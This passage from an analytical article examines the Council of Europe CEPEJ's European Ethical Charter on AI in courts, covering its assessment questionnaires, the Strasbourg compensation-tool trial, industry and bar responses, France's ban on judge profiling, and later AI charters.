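Quiniou and Alexandra Tsvetkova, both members of the new advisory board, developed the CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023), the questionnaire that the plenary adopted in December 2023. It has 29 main questions and covers 14 risks, among them judge profiling, forced use of AI and generative AI that invents legal provisions. Court administrators are supposed to complete it before they buy or develop a system, though they can ask a vendor to do so as part of a tender. Certain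 answers lead to the advice "you should reconsider deploying this AI system", but there is no total score.

A completed copy of the form exists for GIADA 2, an Italian system for allocating cases and managing court work. The respondent reported that the supplier and a mixed team from the courts had checked the system for bias and found none, but that there had been no independent outside audit. The respondent also stated that the problem the system was meant to solve was clearly defined, but left the space for describing it blank. Users were not clearly told that they were dealing with AI, which, according to the form, should be corrected before deployment.

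In the 2023 wording, one yes-or-no question covered both whether the source code was auditable and whether a trade secret was likely to hinder an audit, so GIADA 2's "yes" is ambiguous. The plenary revised the questionnaire in June 2025. In the CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), the question is whether an audit is possible without secrets that limit it.

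The invented compensation tool does worse on the 2025 questionnaire than on the checklist. Its purpose and setting are clear, so the opening questions cause no difficulty. But it works from statistics, so it cannot give legal grounds for its estimates. Since it only assists judges, the court must check that they know about this limitation. If the tool decided cases itself, the court should reconsider deploying it.

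The main difference is in question 13, on whether anyone has audited the data, model or results for bias. If the court tests the tool with different postcodes and discovers the gap between districts, it must state whether the gap could lead to discrimination, what causes it and what anyone has done about it. If the court cannot identify the cause, or takes no measures, it should reconsider deploying the tool. Good answers on the other four principles no longer make up for either failure.

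All this depends on the court carrying out the audit. If it answers that nobody has done one, the advice is only to "consider" an audit before deployment, so a court that never looks for bias gets a milder warning than one that finds it and does nothing. The court may also rely on an audit by the vendor. The Charter's second principle includes socio-economic background among sensitive data, but the questionnaire's list of types of discrimination omits it, so the court would have to enter the invented tool's bias under "other".

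The questionnaire is also surprisingly mild on criminal justice. If a system contributes to decisions about whether to deprive people of their liberty, the court must say whether the system encourages release and alternative measures over prison. Neither answer leads to the advice to reconsider, even though the CEPEJ had placed profiling individuals in criminal cases in its most restrictive class.

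The pilot of the Assessment Tool included no high-risk systems, according to the Council of Europe's report on it, so courts have yet to show how well the tool works on the systems that matter most. The pilot also did not test the questionnaire at the stage when a court can most easily refuse to buy a system, because participants assessed systems that were already in use or being introduced.

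## How courts, legal-tech companies and scholars responded

### The trial at the Strasbourg court

A court tested the Charter almost as soon as the CEPEJ adopted it. In December 2018, judges at the Strasbourg Regional Court, a court of first instance, began using a case-law tool to help them set compensation for bodily injury. The Institut des hautes études sur la justice (IHEJ), a French institute for judicial studies, ran the trial with the CEPEJ under the auspices of the Justice Ministry. The court's president, Thierry Ghera, wrote in *Une expérimentation des principes de la Charte éthique européenne* that the organisers had meant to comply with the Charter from the start.

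Injury awards were a sensible place to start because a victim's compensation could depend on the region. The French appeal courts had drawn up their own scales, and the Court of Cassation does not review the sums because they depend on the facts. The tool gave the Strasbourg judges statistics and past decisions from all the appeal courts. According to Ghera, the judges first worked through each case in the usual way and then consulted the tool, which might change their minds.

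The judges told Ghera that it was a very fine tool and they could combine and refine their search criteria much more than in their usual databases. The judges in the 2017 appeal-court trial had complained of the opposite. Ghera and Harold Epineuse, a CEPEJ expert, presented the results to the Working Group in March 2019. According to the CEPEJ's meeting report, the IHEJ worked with the CEPEJ and the University of Strasbourg to draft a memorandum on how to run the trial. The organisers consulted the judges before and after the trial, and the judges found the tool "most satisfactory" in both efficiency and conformity with the Charter. Ghera told the meeting that using the Charter as the reference had been a key factor in the trial's success.

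Both presenters had an interest in that conclusion. Epineuse also worked for the IHEJ, so he was connected to both bodies that ran the trial. Neither Ghera's text nor the meeting report names the software, gives the number of judges who took part or compares awards made with and without the tool. The interviews by Licoppe and Dumoulin come closest to an outside study, but they concern the 2017 trial, so they cannot confirm the Strasbourg result.

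Ghera judged the tool rather generously against the five principles and found it compliant with all of them. For transparency, he cited an external audit, but the auditors he named were the IHEJ, the ministry, the Strasbourg law faculty and the CEPEJ, all of which were backing the trial. On discrimination, he argued that compensation for a broken leg has nothing to do with the victim's origins or beliefs. That is how the law should work, but it does not show how courts have decided. If past awards were lower for some groups, the tool would have reproduced the difference, and Ghera mentioned no test for this.

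The decision to give the tool to judges alone is even harder to reconcile with the Charter. Ghera presented this as a safeguard, because insurers might use such a tool to discourage people from going to court. However, the Study called for the parties to be able to dispute any compensation scale a court relied on, and the fifth principle requires that litigants be told about AI processing of their case. Ghera treated the judge as the only user whose control mattered, and did not say whether anyone told the litigants.

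Ghera hoped to extend the trial to maintenance payments in divorce cases before the end of 2019. He also suggested a trial at a planned national court for payment orders, which would handle about 500,000 cases a year. The Working Group wanted similar trials in other countries. It is unclear whether any of these trials took place.

Other evidence on French judges' attitudes is mixed and does not concern the Charter directly. Dalloz Actualité's *Les réticences du milieu judiciaire face aux legaltechs* reported on a study in which 85% of the judges who replied broadly favoured analysing decisions by algorithm. Only 67 of the 197 judges contacted replied, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to do so. In December 2019 the French government was still citing the trial at Rennes and Douai, saying in the ministerial answer printed in *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur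 juridique* that lawyers as well as judges had found the software tested there unsuitable.

### Publicity and professional bodies

The CEPEJ promoted the Charter internationally. civile.it's *The Ethical Charter presented in conferences and seminars* lists twelve events between September 2018 and March 2019, including some in Seoul and Dubai. In London, the CEPEJ's executive secretary gave evidence to the Law Society of England and Wales, which was examining algorithms in the justice system. Clementina Barbaro of the secretariat presented the Charter to the French national bar in September 2018, according to the CEPEJ's website.

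All the speakers named on the civile.it list were CEPEJ officials or experts, so the list records the CEPEJ's own efforts and gives little evidence of what audiences thought. The presentations to EU institutions have the same limitation. The European Commission's representative promised to follow the CEPEJ's work on the Charter "with great interest", but this did not commit the Commission to any action. The Working Group seems to have recognised the limits of publicity. In March 2019 it made putting the Charter into practice its first priority, ahead of a booklet for non-specialists and further translations.

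Some professional bodies, including the International Association of Judges (IAJ), only reported the Charter's adoption. The IAJ's short notice, *Council of Europe' CEPEJ adopts first European Ethical Charter*, gives no opinion of the text. The association's secretary-general, who attended the plenary, also chaired another of the CEPEJ's working groups. The bailiffs' union, the UIHJ, which had taken part in the drafting meetings, called the Charter "a fundamental document" but did not discuss any of the principles in detail. The CCJE, the council of European judges that the Working Group had decided to consult in 2018, listed the Charter among the texts it took into account in a 2023 opinion.

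The strongest endorsement came from France. In *Déclaration commune*, Lasserre, Féral-Schuhl and Boré (2020) supported the Charter's principles and said that ensuring respect for them was indispensable. Bruno Lasserre was vice-president of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Christiane Féral-Schuhl chaired the national bar council, the Conseil national des barreaux (CNB), and Louis Boré headed the bar whose members plead before the two highest courts.

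The three signatories also wanted a public authority to supervise the algorithms and the reuse of court decisions, with their own institutions involved. They thus endorsed the Charter's content but asked for the enforcement it lacked. The demand predated the Charter, since they were quoting the Cadiet report of November 2017, which had recommended regulating predictive tools.

In October 2020 the CNB proposed its own charter on the use of judicial data. It included the CEPEJ's five principles and added eleven, among them explainability, responsibility and compensation. Some of the additions, such as transparency and security, overlap with the original five. Responsibility is new, because the CEPEJ's principles do not specify who is responsible for a tool's mistakes.

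Five years later, the Paris bar still gave the Charter its own section in a white paper on AI (Barreau de Paris, 2025). The bar placed it beside the EU's AI Act under the heading "binding European regulation", although the Charter is not binding.

### What the companies said

Legal-tech companies said very little about the Charter, and had also said little in the CEPEJ's 2018 survey. They stated their views most clearly in 2021, at five workshops on the ethics of reusing court decisions that the Justice Ministry held with the Conseil d'État and the Court of Cassation. Quiniou, who had written the CEPEJ's certification study, presented the Charter there. The ministry's *Cycle d'ateliers sur l'éthique de la réutilisation des décisions de justice* (2022) records what the participants thought of the options for regulation.

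France Digitale, a trade body for start-ups, sent a delegation that included the legal publishers Doctrine and Lexbase. It argued that data protection law and other existing rules were enough, and that further regulation would be unnecessary and possibly contrary to EU law. It would accept only an optional scheme for professional users of the data, and it thought only a charter like those of the CEPEJ, the CNB or the association Open Law could meet that condition. France Digitale liked the charters because nobody could enforce them, which was what worried the CNB.

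Prédictice attended as part of a group of information companies. This group, together with publishers and the specialist press, suggested a licence and a new charter for decisions with the names removed. They also wanted professionals to have the complete decisions, and accepted a stricter licence and checks by a dedicated body for these. They were more willing than France Digitale to accept supervision, but they would also have gained access to more data. The ministry's summary of their position does not mention the CEPEJ's Charter.

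The participants generally thought a charter would be cheap, easy to update and ready within one or two years, but would not control how people reused the decisions. They expected certification to take about five years and feared it could keep new companies out of the market. They reached no consensus. The ministry and the two high courts took no position, even though the Conseil d'État's vice-president had signed the call for a regulator the year before.

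There is even less evidence of how individual companies responded. Doctrine's *Code of Conduct on Generative AI* does not mention the CEPEJ, but in it the company says it has signed the CNB's charter, so it has indirectly accepted the CEPEJ's five principles. Predictice's co-founder, Larret-Chahine (2018), wrote about the ethics of predictive justice software in *L'éthique de la justice prédictive* three months before the CEPEJ adopted the Charter. Predictice named guides by the French cybersecurity and data protection agencies as the models for its later charter on handling lawyers' confidential data, the *Lawyer Cloud Act*. Case Law Analytics appears not to have taken a public position on the Charter.

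### France's ban on judge analytics

The French parliament went further than the CEPEJ on judge profiling. Article 33 of Law 2019-222, of 23 March 2019, made it a criminal offence to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Lupo (2022), in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains the ban as an attempt to prevent "forum shopping" (searching for a favourable court), which the Study had also warned about. Companies in the United States were already selling profiles of judges.

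The CEPEJ had only listed judge profiling among the uses that needed further scientific study. The experts had also suggested, as a precaution, keeping professionals' names out of raw databases. France, by contrast, leaves judges' names in published decisions unless this would endanger someone's safety or privacy, but forbids people to use them for profiling. It removes the parties' names from every published decision. Readers can still see who decided a case, which the experts also thought necessary. The drawback is that the data needed for profiling are public, so the authorities have to catch anyone who breaks the rule.

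The ban may also hinder the further study that the CEPEJ wanted. The ministry describes it as covering any reuse with one of the forbidden aims. It would apparently apply to an academic studying whether a judge's record reveals anything beyond local conditions, as well as to a company selling litigation strategy.

In other respects the ban is narrow, because it protects judges and clerks but not lawyers, whose representatives at the 2021 workshops also worried about profiling. The publishers and information companies wanted a charter to specify more precisely which kinds of profiling were forbidden, which suggests that the law had left them unsure. France Digitale, however, cited the ban as one reason no further rules were necessary. The president of CanLII, which publishes Canadian court decisions, told the workshops that statistical and predictive analysis of case law caused little controversy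 in Canada.

The ban became law less than four months after the CEPEJ adopted the Charter, but neither Lupo nor the ministry attributes it to the Charter. The timing alone is weak evidence of influence, because France had been debating what people might do with published decisions since at least 2016.

### What scholars and lawyers made of it

Lexing's *L'émergence d'un droit souple fondamental* (2019), one of the first published comments on the Charter, described it as an early example of "fundamental soft law", meaning regulation through shared values. This description places the Charter in a wider trend but does not evaluate its principles.

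Lupo's study is more useful because it compares the Charter's content with that of other texts. Lupo collected 108 documents on AI ethics, and two researchers coded them sentence by sentence, finding 70 principles. Transparency appeared in 83% of the documents and non-discrimination in 80%, and both are among the most frequent principles in the Charter. Lupo concluded that AI in the courts carries many of the same risks as AI elsewhere, and that anyone regulating it should learn from other fields.

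The comparison also showed that the Charter's principles do not discuss who is responsible when a system fails, a subject covered in 54% of the documents. They do not mention involving stakeholders in development (38%), the effect on jobs (27%), consent (21%) or an ethical advisory board (17%). Lupo was surprised that the five principles do not cover assessing whether a system complies with them, although the checklist in the appendix partly makes up for this.

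Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. To compare like with like, Lupo left out the Study, where the experts dealt with judges' names and the data in published decisions. The Charter does not use "consent" in Lupo's sense, but litigants can object to AI processing, which comes close. According to the Council of Europe, the CEPEJ also set up an AI advisory board in 2022, the year Lupo's article came out, as part of its follow-up to the Charter. The missing rule on responsibility is more serious. If a judge relies on a faulty estimate, the losing party cannot tell from the Charter whether to blame the judge, the developer or the ministry that bought the software.

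Lupo wrote that pointing out the gaps was not a criticism of the CEPEJ, and praised it for involving experts from several fields, citing Zlătescu and Zlătescu (2019). Lupo was not a complete outsider, having presented an early version of the work at seminars that Francesco Contini, one of the Charter's experts, had helped organise. But the method is open enough for others to repeat, and the list of gaps does not seem to have been softened to favour a colleague.

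The most obvious objection to the Charter is that nobody has to follow it. Lupo quotes Rességuier and Rodrigues, who wrote of AI ethics in general that "ethics has no teeth", and describes the fear of "ethics washing", in which companies adopt ethical principles to avoid legal regulation. France Digitale's position in 2021 gives some support to that fear. In reply, Lupo argues that ethical texts are quicker to write than laws and can prepare the way for them, and that the Charter refers to rights in the European Convention on Human Rights that are already binding. The last point is true but doesn't help the Charter much, because a litigant can rely on the right to a fair trial whether or not the Charter exists, and the Convention binds states rather than software companies.

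A second complaint is that the Charter is vague. At the 2021 workshops, the legal scholar Aurore Hyde said that international texts on AI use related terms, such as transparency, explainability and accountability, that mean different things, and that public authorities would have to define the duties precisely. In the Strasbourg trial, for example, a court president could count the trial's own backers as external auditors without contradicting the Charter. In the Charter's defence, general wording can cover both a search engine and a risk score, and it goes out of date more slowly. The CEPEJ did not supply more detail until it produced the Assessment Tool, five years after adopting the principles.

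The freedom to ignore a tool may also not be enough to keep judges in control of it. Bénédicte Fauvarque-Cosson of the Conseil d'État and the law professor Anne Debet told the workshops that even ordinary compensation scales put judges under the pressure to conform that the Study had described.

Ghera's account contains the best practical answer, which is that the judge should reach a provisional view before looking at the statistics. The Charter would have been stronger with this rule. But Ghera relied on what colleagues said they did, and a judge with a heavy caseload has an obvious reason to look at the statistics first. Training would help too, although Lupo found only one reference to it in the Charter's principles.

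### Later texts

The CEPEJ has built the Charter into its later work. Its guidelines on publishing court decisions online include the Charter's principles among the standards that should guide databases of those decisions. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*, which the plenary adopted in December 2025, require courts to follow the Charter as well as the European Convention on Human Rights and the Council of Europe's treaties on AI and data protection.

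The CEPEJ also used these guidelines to fill some of the gaps Lupo had found. It called for training and for a risk assessment before a court deploys a system, and said the state should remain liable for any damage. It was also firmer about control, stating that AI output is never binding and that everyone must have access to a human judge.

Courts' use of AI had changed by then. In an October 2025 survey for the guidelines, to which 33 of 43 member states replied, 46% of respondents said their courts used generative AI, most commonly for summarising documents and similar editorial work. No respondent mentioned using it to produce numerical estimates of case outcomes, the purpose for which vendors had sold the predictive software of 2018. The question covered only generative AI, so some courts may have been using older statistical tools.

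The clearest sign of the Charter's influence on a national court comes from France. The working group that prepared the Cour de cassation (2025) report on AI interviewed about twenty people, including CEPEJ representatives. Vie publique's *Intelligence artificielle et justice* (2025), a summary on a French public information site, links the report's ethical principles to the 2018 Charter.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which is not part of the Council of Europe, adopted its own charter on 26 January 2026. The CJEU's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter* (2026) does not cite the CEPEJ but refers to EU legislation and to the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. It shares several of the CEPEJ's concerns, including that judges who rely too much on AI could stop case law from developing. It is more specific than the CEPEJ's charter about responsibility,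 making the person who produces a document with AI accountable for the result. Both charters call for transparency and non-discrimination, but so do about four in five of the documents Lupo examined, which makes the overlap poor evidence that the court drew on the CEPEJ's work.
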